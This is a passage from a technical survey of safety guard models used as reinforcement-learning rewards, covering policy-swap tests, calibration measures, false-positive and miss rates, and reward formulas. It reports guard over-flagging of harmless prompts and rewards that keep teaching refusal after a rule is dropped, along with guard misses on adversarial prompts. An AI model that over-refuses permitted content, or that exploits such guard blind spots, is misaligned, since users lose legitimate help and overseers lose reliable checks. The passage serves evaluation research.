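*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found guards close to this extreme. Its benchmark has 265 images and 28 policies, and nearly every image is acceptable under some policies and forbidden under others. For example, a policy for medical education permits nudity that a family-safe policy blocks. The paper reports F1 and a Policy Shift Score, which gives credit only when a model handles such a change of policy correctly. Both scores are out of 100 here.

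| Model | F1 | Policy Shift Score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 61.0 | 2.4 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9 | 72.1 |

GPT-5.4 has the lowest F1 in the table, yet it follows policy changes far better than the two small models above it.

PolicyShiftGuard, the researchers' own guard, learned from matched pairs: one image, one policy that blocks it and one that passes it. Part of its training loss is

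$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}}=\max\big(0,\ m-[s_{\text{block}}-s_{\text{pass}}]\big),$$

where $s$ is the model's score for "unsafe" under each policy. The loss reaches zero only when the blocking policy's score is higher by at least the margin $m$. Even so, the 7-billion-parameter version was right 86.3% of the time on the kinds of policy it had trained on and 69.9% on held-out ones. A team's own policy will usually be of the second kind, so the swap test should use that policy and not one from the guard's documentation.

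Their labelling method is worth copying for text. Three vision models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it showed a real weapon, and a majority vote settled disagreements. Fixed rules then turned these facts into the right verdict under each policy. The shop could likewise record, once for each reply, whether it gives steps and whose lock it concerns, then work out the right verdict under every version of O1.

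### Deleting a rule does not permit the content

*Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* reports the three-version test for CSRM. The responses came from BeaverTails, a public set of questions and answers labelled with 14 harm categories, and each violated a single category. Under the strict policy, CSRM labelled 84.3% of them unsafe. Removing the category lowered that by only 12.5 points, to 71.8%, whereas explicitly allowing the content lowered it by 70.8 points, to 13.5%. Verdicts on other categories shifted by only 2 and 4 points, so the edits mainly affected the category they targeted.

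Deleting a rule from the policy changes the reward only a little. Suppose four of eight rollouts answer a question that the old rule covered and the other four refuse. At the BeaverTails rates, CSRM would flag about 3.4 of the four answers before the deletion and 2.9 after it. Refusing would still score better, so training would keep teaching the model to refuse something the policy no longer forbids. If the policy explicitly permitted the answers, CSRM would flag about 0.5 of the four.

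Some of the remaining flags may be defensible, because a response labelled with one of the 14 categories may also fit the wording of another. The researchers attribute the remaining flags to a bias toward common safety norms left over from training, which is the more worrying explanation for a team whose policy departs from those norms.

The permission should also replace the old prohibition. In a further test, the researchers gave CSRM a rule forbidding the content, a rule allowing it, or both. Over all 599 responses, it flagged 91% under the prohibition, under 2% under the permission, and 27% under both. The rate under both rules varied widely by topic, with CSRM flagging 9% of the privacy violations but 83% of the financial crimes. A forgotten clause in a long policy could therefore make the reward unintentionally lenient on one topic and strict on another.

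Specialised training doesn't guarantee that a guard will follow its policy better than a general model. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) took conversations that broke a rule, removed only that rule from the policy, and counted how often the guard's verdict changed to safe. Qwen3-4B, a general model, changed its verdict in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a guard built for custom policies, changed its verdict in 36%. Because the paper introduces a competing guard, a team considering DynaGuard should repeat the test on its own rules.

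Deleting the whole policy is a poor substitute for deleting one rule, because it doesn't show whether a guard can drop that rule while enforcing the rest. In the same experiment, all three models called nearly everything safe when the prompt contained no policy, which is consistent with following the policy perfectly.

### Edits that should change nothing

A guard can also fail in the opposite way, by changing its verdict when only the wording of the policy has changed. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, give a procedure for measuring this:

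1. Run the same prompt three times at temperature zero and compare the verdicts in pairs. The share of pairs that disagree is the jitter, the amount of change that happens with no edit at all.
2. Rewrite the policy without changing its meaning. They reordered clauses, replaced phrases such as "must not" with "is prohibited from", or moved the exceptions into a section at the front.
3. Subtract the jitter from the share of verdicts that changed. They treat an excess above 5 percentage points as a practical failure.

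If 3% of pairs disagree on a rerun and 10% of verdicts change after a rewrite, the excess is 7 percentage points and the guard fails the check.

The second step is hard because a rewrite can read like a paraphrase and still change the policy. For example, changing "unsafe unless a rule allows it" to "safe unless a rule forbids it" reverses the default for borderline cases. Three annotators therefore checked each rewrite for changes in scope, exceptions, burden of proof and three other properties.

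Weng and colleagues tested four small general models that judged records of AI agents' actions. Rewriting the policy without changing its meaning changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the jitter, and moving the exceptions had the largest effect in three of the four models. Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, almost always in the right direction. The smallest effect of a real change was over three times the largest effect of a rewrite, so the figures don't support the researchers' conclusion that meaningful and meaningless edits affect verdicts to a comparable degree. Even so, a 9-point excess over the jitter is a lot for a reward. A larger model, GPT-5.6-sol, showed no excess, so the problem isn't inherent in the method.

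Rule order is easy to test because shuffling a list of independent rules can't change its meaning. Li, Zhao and Xiao compared the original order with three other orders on GuardSet-X, a set of policy-based safety cases.

| Guard | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, other orders | Verdicts that stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.6% | 72.8% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 77.3% | 77.7% | 89.1% |
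| GuardReasoner-3B | 60.7% | 67.1% | 65.7% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.7% | 74.2% | 86.7% |

Accuracy alone can hide the problem. Qwen3-4B with reasoning was about equally accurate in every order, yet roughly one in nine of its verdicts depended on the order. A team that finds this in its guard can at least keep the order and wording the same throughout training, so that the guard judges all rollouts by the same standard.

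### Names that override definitions

The names in a policy can also affect the verdict. This matters most for decision models such as Jev, which return a probability for each option the developer supplies and write no text. The developer gives each option a short name and states the rule in its definition.

Sun, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free*, swapped the definitions of two options on 1,200 questions and changed nothing else. For example, if "yes" had meant that a person should inspect a case, it now meant that nobody needed to. A model that follows the definitions would therefore return the other name after the swap. Laya, an open model, returned the same name as before on 76.9% of questions when the names were "yes" and "no", compared with 6.5% when they were "0" and "1". For Jev, the figures were 32.5% and 2.1%.

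After the yes/no swap, Laya's AUC, the chance that a true case scores above a false one, fell from 93.8% to 23.2%, which is worse than random. Using these scores as a reward would train a model toward the behaviour the definition forbids, and no choice of threshold would fix this.

*Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2026) traced the cause to one line of code. Laya's software gives the model each option's name followed by its definition. VON, another open model, receives only the definition, and renaming its options has no effect. When the researchers removed the names from Laya's input, its accuracy with misleading names rose from 13.6% to 80.7%. When they added names to VON's input, its accuracy fell from 85.1% to 22.8%. Neither model's weights changed.

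General-purpose language models have the same weakness. On routing questions where only the definition stated the rule, Qwen2.5-7B was 12 points more accurate when the options were called A and B than when they had meaningful names. A team that uses a general-purpose model as its guard should check for this weakness too.

The check involves asking the same question twice with different option names and comparing the probabilities. It takes two calls and no labelled data. A similar check for a guard is to rename "Break-ins" to "Category 1" and keep the guideline. Changing the answer words "safe" and "unsafe" is reasonable for a general model, but a guard fine-tuned to produce those words may stop working properly.

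Neutral names can lower accuracy, because a good name carries useful information. On ordinary classification tasks, they lowered Laya's accuracy from 84.9% to 79.7%. Sun and colleagues saw accuracy fall from 56.4% to 27.8% on questions with three to sixteen options when letters replaced the names.

Azizi and colleagues also found that the decision models, including VON, largely ignored negation in yes/no questions. A team using one of these models should ask it both whether a response breaks the policy and whether it complies, and check that the probabilities of "yes" add up to about 1.

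### Results on unfamiliar policies

Published benchmarks can help a team choose which guards to test. The two in the next table measure different things. DynaBench contains multi-turn conversations, each with its own list of rules. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *SafePyramid* that many of those rules, such as "Never use emojis", test instruction following more than safety. CoSApien has 40 prompts for each of five organisations. One is a public prosecutor, whose policy allows descriptions of how people commit violent crimes. The CSRM researchers generated a response to each prompt with Mistral-7B, a model with little safety training, and had the guards classify the responses.

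| Guard | DynaBench F1 | CoSApien F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 0.131 | 0.840 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.664 | 0.859 |
| DynaGuard-8B | 0.731 | 0.782 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.734 | 0.814 |
| CSRM | 0.758 | 0.946 |

Llama Guard 3 nearly fails on DynaBench but does well on CoSApien, probably because most CoSApien categories, such as violence and sexual content, are similar to the ones it learned. A high CoSApien score is therefore weak evidence that a guard can apply an unusual rule.

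The DynaBench scores are less impressive than they look. About half the conversations contain a violation, so a guard that flagged every one would score about 0.66, the same as gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. This assumes the test had the usual mix of cases; the CSRM paper gives its size as 543 in one place and 1,200 in another. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has no guard training, comes within 0.024 of CSRM. The CSRM paper suggests that this is because the rules resemble ordinary instructions, and notes that models without guard training tend to flag too much.

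*UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for doubt. The researchers trained a small guard, built from Qwen3Guard, to recognise the same case whether it appears as a prompt, a conversation or a record of agents at work. The training data contained no custom policies, yet the guard scored 74.93 out of 100 on DynaBench, about level with CSRM. The researchers then added policy-conditioned examples from the training portion of PolicyGuardBench, which tests whether a guard can tell if an agent's actions break a given policy. The guard mostly learned that benchmark's kind of policy. Its F1 on the test portion of PolicyGuardBench rose from 64.78 to 70.26, but its score rose only from 74.93 to 75.32 on DynaBench and from 66.40 to 66.54 on ATBench, a test of agent safety.

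Scores for the same guard also vary between papers. Pham and colleagues report a DynaBench F1 of 70.41 for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. Feng and colleagues measured a recall of 2.3% for the 8-billion-parameter version, which implies an F1 below 5. The difference in size can't plausibly explain this gap, so the prompt or the scoring must differ.

OpenAI's multi-policy accuracy requires the right verdict on every policy in the prompt. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3%, and GPT-5 with reasoning scored 43.2%. These scores are harder to interpret because OpenAI doesn't state how many policies each prompt contained, so a team can't work out the accuracy per policy. They are useful for ranking models on that test, but they don't show how often a verdict changes correctly after a policy edit.

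SafePyramid's policies are closer to a real company's rules. It pairs 1,000 conversations with policies of about 20 rules each, at three levels of difficulty, and the model must identify the exact set of broken rules. At the first level, each rule applies independently. The second adds exceptions that waive a rule and conditions that tighten one. The third rewrites the policy in invented terms, so that a model can't rely on what it already knows about safety. GPT-5.5, the best of the 15 models tested, identified the exact set in 54.0% of cases at the first level, 35.3% at the second and 12.9% at the third. A reward needs only the overall verdict, which is easier, but the drop in accuracy from the first level to the second is a good reason to include exceptions in a swap test.

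### Public benchmarks encode conflicting policies

Qwen3Guard's scores on Aegis and OpenAI's moderation set have already shown that F1 depends on whose labels count as correct. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* also gives other guards' F1 scores for classifying user prompts on these two sets.

| Guard | Aegis | OpenAI's moderation set |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 89.4 | 72.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 71.5 | 79.5 |
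| ShieldGemma-27B | 69.0 | 80.5 |

WildGuard is the best of the three under Aegis's strict labels and the worst under OpenAI's permissive ones, where it flags too much. Both scores are valid, but averaging them would hide what a team needs to know about the guard, namely whose standard it matches.

The conflict is smaller for responses, which are what a guard used as a reward has to judge. Switching the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard between its strict and loose modes changes its F1 by up to 15 points on the English prompt benchmarks but by at most 6 on the response benchmarks. The Qwen team suspects that some benchmarks label borderline questions safe because the chatbot is expected to answer them safely, while others label the questions themselves unsafe.

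With a policy-conditioned guard, a team can at least put a benchmark's own policy in the prompt. OpenAI did this with its moderation set and internal policies, and both gpt-oss-safeguard models scored 82.9, slightly above every guard in the table. This is a fairer test, but it still measures agreement with OpenAI's standard. To find out whether a guard suits the hardware shop, someone has to label responses under the shop's own rules.

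## Measuring false positives, misses and calibration

Suppose a training run produces 10,000 rollouts, 2% of them harmful. A guard with 90% recall and a 3% false-positive rate (the share of harmless rollouts it flags) catches 180 of the 200 harmful rollouts and flags 294 of the 9,800 harmless ones. So 62% of its penalties fall on harmless rollouts, although both error rates look acceptable.

The percentage depends on how common harmful rollouts are, as the table shows for the same guard.

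| Harmful share of rollouts | Harmful ones flagged | Harmless ones flagged | Penalties that fall on harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,800 | 240 | 12% |
| 2% | 180 | 294 | 62% |
| 0.5% | 45 | 299 | 87% |

During a successful run, the trained model moves down the rows of this table because it writes fewer harmful answers while the guard stays the same. Even if all eight rollouts for a prompt are harmless, the guard has a 22% chance of flagging at least one, assuming its errors are independent. GRPO penalises a flagged rollout most when it is the only one flagged in its group.

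Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, weighs the two kinds of error with a simple cost formula:

$$R=(1-\pi)\cdot\text{false-positive rate}+\pi\lambda\cdot\text{miss rate}$$

Here $\pi$ is the harmful share and $\lambda$ is the number of false positives that count as much as one miss. Hu also measured four guards on the same set of items, half of which were harmful. The last two columns apply the formula to those results with $\lambda=1$.

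| Guard | False positives | Misses | Cost if 50% are harmful | Cost if 2% are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (7B) | 13.1% | 10.9% | 0.120 | 0.131 |
| Aegis (7B) | 18.7% | 16.7% | 0.177 | 0.187 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 4.8% | 34.5% | 0.197 | 0.054 |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 3.8% | 50.2% | 0.270 | 0.047 |

At 2% and with $\lambda$ set to 1, the guard with the lowest weighted error misses half of all harmful content. This is a good reason not to use that setting for a reward, since each miss teaches the trained model to write more harmful content. At 2%, WildGuard has the lowest weighted error of the four only if a miss counts as more than about 17 false positives. Hu's rates are useful for a shortlist, but WildGuard and Aegis were trained on data that overlaps with some of the test items, and many of the test items are user prompts rather than responses.

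### Labelling the trained model's own responses

A guard's error rates depend on the text it judges, so a team should measure them on responses from the model it is training. The error rates also depend on the prompts. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) paired each of 250 safe responses with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. With the unsafe prompt, Qwen3Guard in strict mode flagged the same responses 42 percentage points more often. The increase was 31 points for WildGuard and 21 for Llama Guard 3. Some of the additional flags may be correct, since an answer can become harmful when the question changes. But the rate for NemoGuard, which has a separate template for judging responses, changed by less than half a point. These false positives are especially harmful in training because the reward should encourage safe answers to harmful questions.

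Responses from late in training can be harder to judge than those in a public test set. For *Jev-as-a-Reward*, annotators labelled 40 late rollouts on which Jev, the decision model that supplied the reward, was uncertain. They considered 31 harmless. GPT-4o-mini flagged 18 of those 31, and the much stronger GPT-5.6-sol flagged 8.

The team should break the results down by category, because an average can hide a weak category. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* reports that CSRM detected 91% of forbidden content overall, including 96% of privacy violations and 95% of violent responses, but only 79% of hate speech and 63% of misinformation. The misinformation figure comes from 16 responses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 85%. The team needs at least 100 harmful examples of each category it cares about. Even then, a measured miss rate of 10% would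 have a margin of error of about six points.

Each language also needs its own sample. Hu's items are all in English, and the CSRM paper leaves multilingual evaluation to future work. If the hardware shop's customers write in Spanish, neither set of results shows how often a guard would wrongly flag a Spanish reply about locks.

Misses take the most work to find. In the opening example, the guard passes 9,526 rollouts, 20 of them harmful, so a random sample of 500 would contain about one miss. It is more efficient to run a second guard over the passed rollouts and label mainly those it flags. Suppose it flags 150 and annotators find 12 harmful ones. They should also label some of the rollouts that both guards passed. If they check 300 of these 9,376 and find no harmful ones, the true rate there could still be as high as 1%, or about 94 more misses. The team should report this range along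 with the 12 misses it found.

Human labels also contain errors. The two annotators for *Jev-as-a-Reward* disagreed on 29 of 200 responses. At least two people should therefore label each response, and the team should decide in advance how to settle disagreements.

The guard's prompt has to be final before these measurements start, because changing it can change the false positive rate. Hu asked Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model, to choose between option A (flag) and option B (don't flag), and it flagged 97% of XSTest's safe prompts. When Hu swapped the two letters, it flagged 33%.

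### What ECE and smECE measure

A false-positive rate treats a verdict of 0.51 like one of 0.99, whereas expected calibration error uses the probabilities themselves. After sorting the responses into bins, it is

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\bar p_b-\bar y_b\big|,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of responses in bin $b$, $N$ is the total, $\bar p_b$ is the guard's average probability of harm in the bin, and $\bar y_b$ is the share that people labelled harmful. The table works through an invented example with 1,000 responses.

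| Average predicted probability of harm | Responses | Labelled harmful | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 800 | 32 (4%) | 0.02 | 0.016 |
| 0.30 | 60 | 12 (20%) | 0.10 | 0.006 |
| 0.70 | 40 | 20 (50%) | 0.20 | 0.008 |
| 0.95 | 100 | 75 (75%) | 0.20 | 0.020 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 139 | | **0.050** |

Although the ECE is only 0.05, a quarter of the responses in the last bin are harmless, and the guard gives them a 95% probability of being harmful. The first bin holds 32 of the 139 harmful responses, nearly all of them confident misses, yet its gap is only 0.02. ECE is therefore a poor way to detect confident misses, because it averages them with hundreds of easy, correct verdicts.

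A guard can have low ECE and still fail to tell harmful responses from harmless ones. If 2% of rollouts are harmful, a guard that gives every rollout a 0.02 probability of harm has an ECE of zero but is useless as a reward. Of the general models Hu ranked, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE and the highest miss rate, 54%.

Hu therefore also computed ECE separately for harmful and harmless items. Llama-3.1-8B had an overall ECE of 0.368, but it scored 0.030 on the harmful items and 0.730 on the harmless ones. Hu binned items by the guard's confidence in its own verdict, whereas the table above bins them by the probability of harm. The two methods can give different ECE values for the same guard, so a team should compare values only within one paper.

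Another problem is that ECE depends on the choice of bins. Suppose half the responses get a probability of 0.499 and are all harmful, while the other half get 0.501 and are all harmless. ECE is about 0.5 if a bin edge at 0.5 separates the two groups, but zero if one bin covers both.

smECE, which Błasiok and Nakkiran proposed, avoids bin edges by using a smooth, bell-shaped window:

$$\mathrm{smECE}_\sigma=\int_0^1\Big|\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i-p_i)\,K_\sigma(p_i,t)\Big|\,dt$$

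The window $K_\sigma$ gives most weight to responses whose predicted probability $p_i$ is close to $t$, the window's centre. The label $y_i$ is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. As the window slides from 0 to 1, the formula adds up the size of the average error under it. Errors in opposite directions cancel only when their predicted probabilities lie within roughly one window width. The method sets the width $\sigma$ to the value at which $\mathrm{smECE}_\sigma$ equals $\sigma$.

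### How well calibrated current guards are

*Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* reports smECE for its own model and several other guards.

| Guard | CoSApien | BeaverTails | WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSRM | 0.076 | 0.017 | 0.047 |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 0.156 | 0.092 | 0.042 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 0.169 | 0.119 | 0.051 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.177 | 0.141 | 0.076 |

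The CoSApien column is the most relevant to a team with its own written policy, and CSRM's calibration error there is about half that of the next best guard. Samples as small as CoSApien's tend to inflate this measure, so the values in that column are imprecise. The other two columns are less informative because CSRM trained on other examples from the same datasets, though ShieldGemma still does slightly better than CSRM on WildGuardMix.

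Adding and removing categories seems to have improved calibration more than the strictness pairs did, although the paper credits the pairs with most of the improvement. In the paper's own results, leaving out the added and removed categories raised smECE on CoSApien from 0.076 to 0.123, and leaving out the strictness pairs as well raised it to 0.141. The pattern on BeaverTails is the same. A team with time to copy only one of the two steps should probably choose the categories.

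Lek and colleagues found that calibration also varies widely between test sets. Llama Guard 3 had an ECE of 0.025 on responses to XSTest prompts and 0.266 on BeaverTails. To estimate the probability of harm, their own guard, LLaDA-Guard, hides some of the words in a response and measures how well it can restore them when the text is labelled safe and again when it is labelled unsafe. The difference between the two log-likelihoods gives the log-odds of harm. Across seven test sets, its average ECE was 0.088, compared with 0.095 for Llama Guard 3, 0.109 for WildGuard and 0.138 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. However, its lead over Llama Guard 3 is small, and it learned a single safety standard from labelled data and takes no written policy.

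Overconfidence is often easy to reduce. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of each verdict by a constant $T$, which the team fits on labelled examples. Hu's best values of $T$ for six general models ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and ECE fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. With $T=5.7$, the value for Mistral-7B, a probability of 0.99 becomes 0.69. Scaling doesn't change the order of the responses or any verdict at a cutoff of 0.5, so a harmful response that scored as safer than a refusal still does.

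Temperature scaling also can't correct for a change in how common harm is. Suppose a guard is perfectly calibrated on a test set that is half harmful, and it gives a response a 0.9 probability of harm, which is odds of 9 to 1. If only 2% of rollouts are harmful, but harmful and harmless responses each look like those in the test set, Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by 0.02/0.98, so the true probability is about 16%. To correct this, the team has to fit both a temperature and a constant shift in the log-odds on a sample with the same share of harmful responses as the training run, and refit the shift as that share falls.

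### Probabilities read after reasoning

A reasoning guard's reasoning usually determines the answer before the guard outputs "safe" or "unsafe", so the probability of that word mainly shows that the verdict matches the preceding text. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes the same effect in general language models used as judges, where the verdict copies a decision the model has already written down.

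In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on safety examples with written reasoning, then tested it as a safety classifier with reasoning turned on and off. Reasoning made its verdicts more accurate on average. But when the researchers set the threshold so that the classifier flagged at most 1% of harmless text, recall was 40.0% without reasoning and 13.8% with it.

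The cause was that reasoning pushed the scores toward 0 and 1. Many uncertain cases scored between 0.3 and 0.7 without reasoning, but with it most scores, including the wrong ones, were below 0.1 or above 0.9. The researchers stopped a Llama model at each word of its reasoning and recorded the probability of "unsafe", which rose from 9% to 99% for one harmless message. Once false positives score as high as real violations, no threshold can separate them. On two of the nine test sets, recall at the 1% limit was zero.

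In principle, the right quantity is an average over all the reasoning the guard might have written:

$$P(\text{unsafe}\mid x)=\sum_{r}P(r\mid x)\,P(\text{unsafe}\mid x,r),$$

where $x$ is the guard's input and $r$ is one possible piece of reasoning. A single run uses one $r$. If seven of ten runs end in "unsafe" with near certainty and three end in "safe", the better estimate is about 0.7, but any single run gives a number close to 0 or 1. Averaging several runs multiplies the cost, and a handful may not be enough. Hu tried agreement among five sampled answers as a measure of confidence, and for all six general models it was worse than the plain token probability at picking out likely errors.

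Asking the guard to state its confidence as a number doesn't solve the problem. Hu found that stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities but worse at identifying errors. Chegini and colleagues report that QwQ-32B, a general reasoning model, had an average recall of 15.5% at the 1% limit when it reasoned and stated its confidence, compared with 30.6% when it was scored by token probabilities without reasoning. Models tend to state a few round numbers, so they give many responses the same score.

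The simplest remedy is to turn the reasoning off when the reward uses the probability. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that general judges were more accurate without reasoning in 30 of 40 comparisons when the score was an average weighted by token probabilities. Chegini and colleagues averaged the scores from both modes, which kept most of the advantages of each, but they tested this on detecting invented facts, not safety. A guard may need its reasoning to apply a complicated written policy, so the team should compare both modes on its own rules.

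### Harmless text that looks alarming

Lek and colleagues tested guards on PHTest, a dataset of harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as "how to kill a mosquito". The table shows the share of these prompts that each guard flagged, along with its average F1 on six other datasets that contain both safe and unsafe items.

| Guard | Harmless PHTest prompts flagged | Average F1 on six other sets |
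|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma (27B) | 2.0% | 35.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 5.2% | 78.1 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B, strict mode) | 19.8% | 82.8 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 23.0% | 84.8 |
| Granite Guardian (2B) | 72.1% | 70.1 |

A team that chose by F1 would pick WildGuard, which flags nearly a quarter of these harmless prompts. ShieldGemma flags few prompts of any kind, so its low false positive rate doesn't show that it can distinguish harmless prompts from harmful ones.

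XSTest and OR-Bench contain only prompts, so the CSRM researchers adapted them for guards that judge responses. For each prompt, they made a pseudo-response of "Sure" followed by the prompt, and asked each guard to classify it under a policy that forbids going along with harmful requests.

| Guard | XSTest F1 | OR-Bench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| CSRM | 0.941 | 0.831 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.918 | 0.469 |
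| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.905 | 0.630 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 0.836 | 0.784 |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 0.831 | 0.644 |

These scores don't show how often a guard would flag a real answer. "Sure" plus a question contains no instructions, so a guard could reasonably call it harmless even when the question is dangerous. F1 also combines false positives and misses, so the 0.469 for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b could come from flagging nearly everything or from missing most of the toxic prompts. The paper gives no separate false-positive rate. The gap between the guards is large enough to justify checking them on real responses.

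Zhang (2026), in *C-Instrument*, reports false positives and misses separately for NVIDIA's Nemotron reasoning guard. On XSTest, the guard flagged 22.4% of the safe prompts and missed 2.5% of the unsafe ones. The safe prompts it flagged included a question about killing someone in the game *Call of Duty*. Zhang generated training data for the guard in pairs of prompts that share a topic or keyword but differ in intent. In one pair, the first prompt asks what a phishing email looks like, and the second asks for help writing a convincing one. If a guard is scored by pair, as in the policy-swap test, it can't do well just by reacting to the word "phishing".

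Responses can be paired the same way. The hardware shop could pair a reply that explains why cheap lock cylinders snap with one that gives the steps for snapping a neighbour's. Both mention the same parts and tools, but O1 forbids only the second.

### Why other tests find mostly misses

The offline results in *Jev-as-a-Reward* seem to contradict this. The researchers tested Jev on 1,609 human-labelled responses from WildGuardTest, 267 of them harmful. They counted a verdict as confident if Jev gave it a probability of at least 0.93. Jev confidently passed 30 of the harmful responses and confidently flagged none of the harmless ones.

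Jev was also the best calibrated of the three guards compared, with an expected calibration error of 0.014, against 0.049 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.056 for WildGuard. This low error is compatible with Jev's 30 confident misses. Jev confidently passed between 1,060 and 1,297 responses, so the 30 harmful ones were about 2% to 3% of them. A guard that gave those responses an average probability of harm of 0.025 would be almost perfectly calibrated on them and would still miss all 30.

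Part of the contradiction comes from the test sets. XSTest has short, alarming prompts that expose false positives, while WildGuardTest has longer, often disguised requests that expose misses. Zhang ran the same Nemotron guard on both sets and on ToxicChat, which contains messages from real users.

| Test set | False positives | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 22.4% | 2.5% |
| WildGuardTest, plain prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% |
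| WildGuardTest, adversarial prompts | 10.8% | 26.7% |
| ToxicChat | 5.9% | 14.4% |

The guard looks far too strict on XSTest, but on the other three sets its miss rate is higher than its false positive rate. After Zhang trained the guard further with GRPO, the false positive rate fell on all four sets, reaching 12.8% on XSTest. The miss rate rose by only half a percentage point on XSTest but from 26.7% to 32.8% on the adversarial prompts, so testing on XSTest alone would not have revealed the larger increase.

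The threshold explains much of the remaining difference. Zhang counted every "unsafe" verdict, however uncertain, while the Jev comparison counted only those with a probability above 0.93. Jev's F1 on the same responses was 0.768, which implies at least 100 wrong verdicts at the usual cutoff of 0.5. Only 30 of these were confident, and the others may include many false positives. Such false positives matter when the reward is the probability that an answer is safe, because a harmless answer with a 0.6 probability of harm gets a reward of only 0.4.

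Raising the threshold from 0.93 to 0.99 cut Jev's confident misses to 5 of the 267 harmful responses (1.9%). But 63% of all responses then fell below the threshold, up from 19%, and would need a second opinion from a slower, more expensive judge.

Open guards have a similar weakness. The researchers set each guard's threshold so that the same share of responses, 19.4%, counted as uncertain. Llama Guard 3 had 29 confident misses and 4 confident false positives, and WildGuard had 33 and 1. Of Jev's 30 confident misses, Llama Guard 3 also missed 15 and WildGuard missed 16. If the errors were independent, Llama Guard 3 would have missed about 3. Adding either as a second guard would leave about half of Jev's confident misses undetected.

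## Turning a verdict into a reward

A guard returns a label or token probabilities, but reinforcement learning needs one number per rollout. The conversion determines which differences between rollouts the trained model can learn from.

### Five reward formulas

Most formulas start from the guard's first output token. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, ran GRPO with Llama Guard 3 as the safety reward. They took the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" and rescaled them to add up to 1:

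$$p=\frac{P(\text{safe})}{P(\text{safe})+P(\text{unsafe})}$$

If the guard assigns probability 0.72 to "safe", 0.08 to "unsafe", and the rest to other tokens, $p$ is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.08) = 0.90. The first three rewards in the table use $p$, and the other two need a guard that returns more than two labels.

| Reward | Formula | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| 0/1 verdict | 1 if $p>0.5$, otherwise 0 | The guard's confidence |
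| Probability | $p$ | How severe the violation is |
| Log-odds | $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ | How severe the violation is |
| Three levels | 1 for safe, 0.5 for controversial, 0 for unsafe | Confidence, and differences within a level |
| Graded severity | A score $s$ from 0 to 1 | Whether a middling score means mild harm or doubt |

With a 0/1 reward, a response that is 60% likely to be safe gets the same reward as one that is 98% likely to be safe, so training doesn't favour the second. Using the probability $p$ as the reward preserves that difference. If the guard is well calibrated, $p$ is also the average 0/1 reward that responses with that score would get under accurate human labelling. But $p$ measures confidence, not severity. Under the hardware shop's policy, a reply that plainly gives out a neighbour's address and one that plainly explains how to break into the house could both get 0.01.

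Log-odds contain the same information as $p$ but space the values differently. Raising $p$ from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 2.4 to the reward, and raising it from 0.99 to 0.9999 adds another 4.6. The largest gains therefore come from making an already confident guard slightly more confident, which is rarely what a team wants. Limiting the log-odds to a range such as −4 to 4 prevents the most extreme cases.

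The value assigned to the middle label can change the sign of a rollout's advantage. Suppose six rollouts are safe, one is controversial and one is unsafe. The controversial rollout's advantage is −1.73 if its label counts as 0, like unsafe, −0.90 if it counts as 0.5, and +0.38 if it counts as 1, like safe. Choosing 0.5 is also a guess, because Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label doesn't mean half as harmful as unsafe.

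In OpenAI's method for GPT-5, Yuan and colleagues give a fully compliant response 1, a severe or definite violation 0, and a borderline, minor violation a score in between. This is the only formula in the table designed to penalise a minor violation less than a serious one. It needs a reward model that can grade severity reliably and a written policy that specifies what makes one violation worse than another.

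### A group of eight by hand

Suppose all eight rollouts for the question about door locks are harmless and the guard gives them probabilities between 0.97 and 0.99. The mean is 0.982 and the standard deviation 0.00634, so the advantage of the lowest-scoring rollout is (0.970 − 0.982) / 0.00634, or −1.89.

| Probability of "safe" | Advantage, 0/1 verdict | Advantage, probability | Advantage, log-odds |
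|---|---|---|---|
| 0.990 | 0 | +1.26 | +1.52 |
| 0.988 | 0 | +0.95 | +1.00 |
| 0.986 | 0 | +0.63 | +0.55 |
| 0.985 | 0 | +0.47 | +0.36 |
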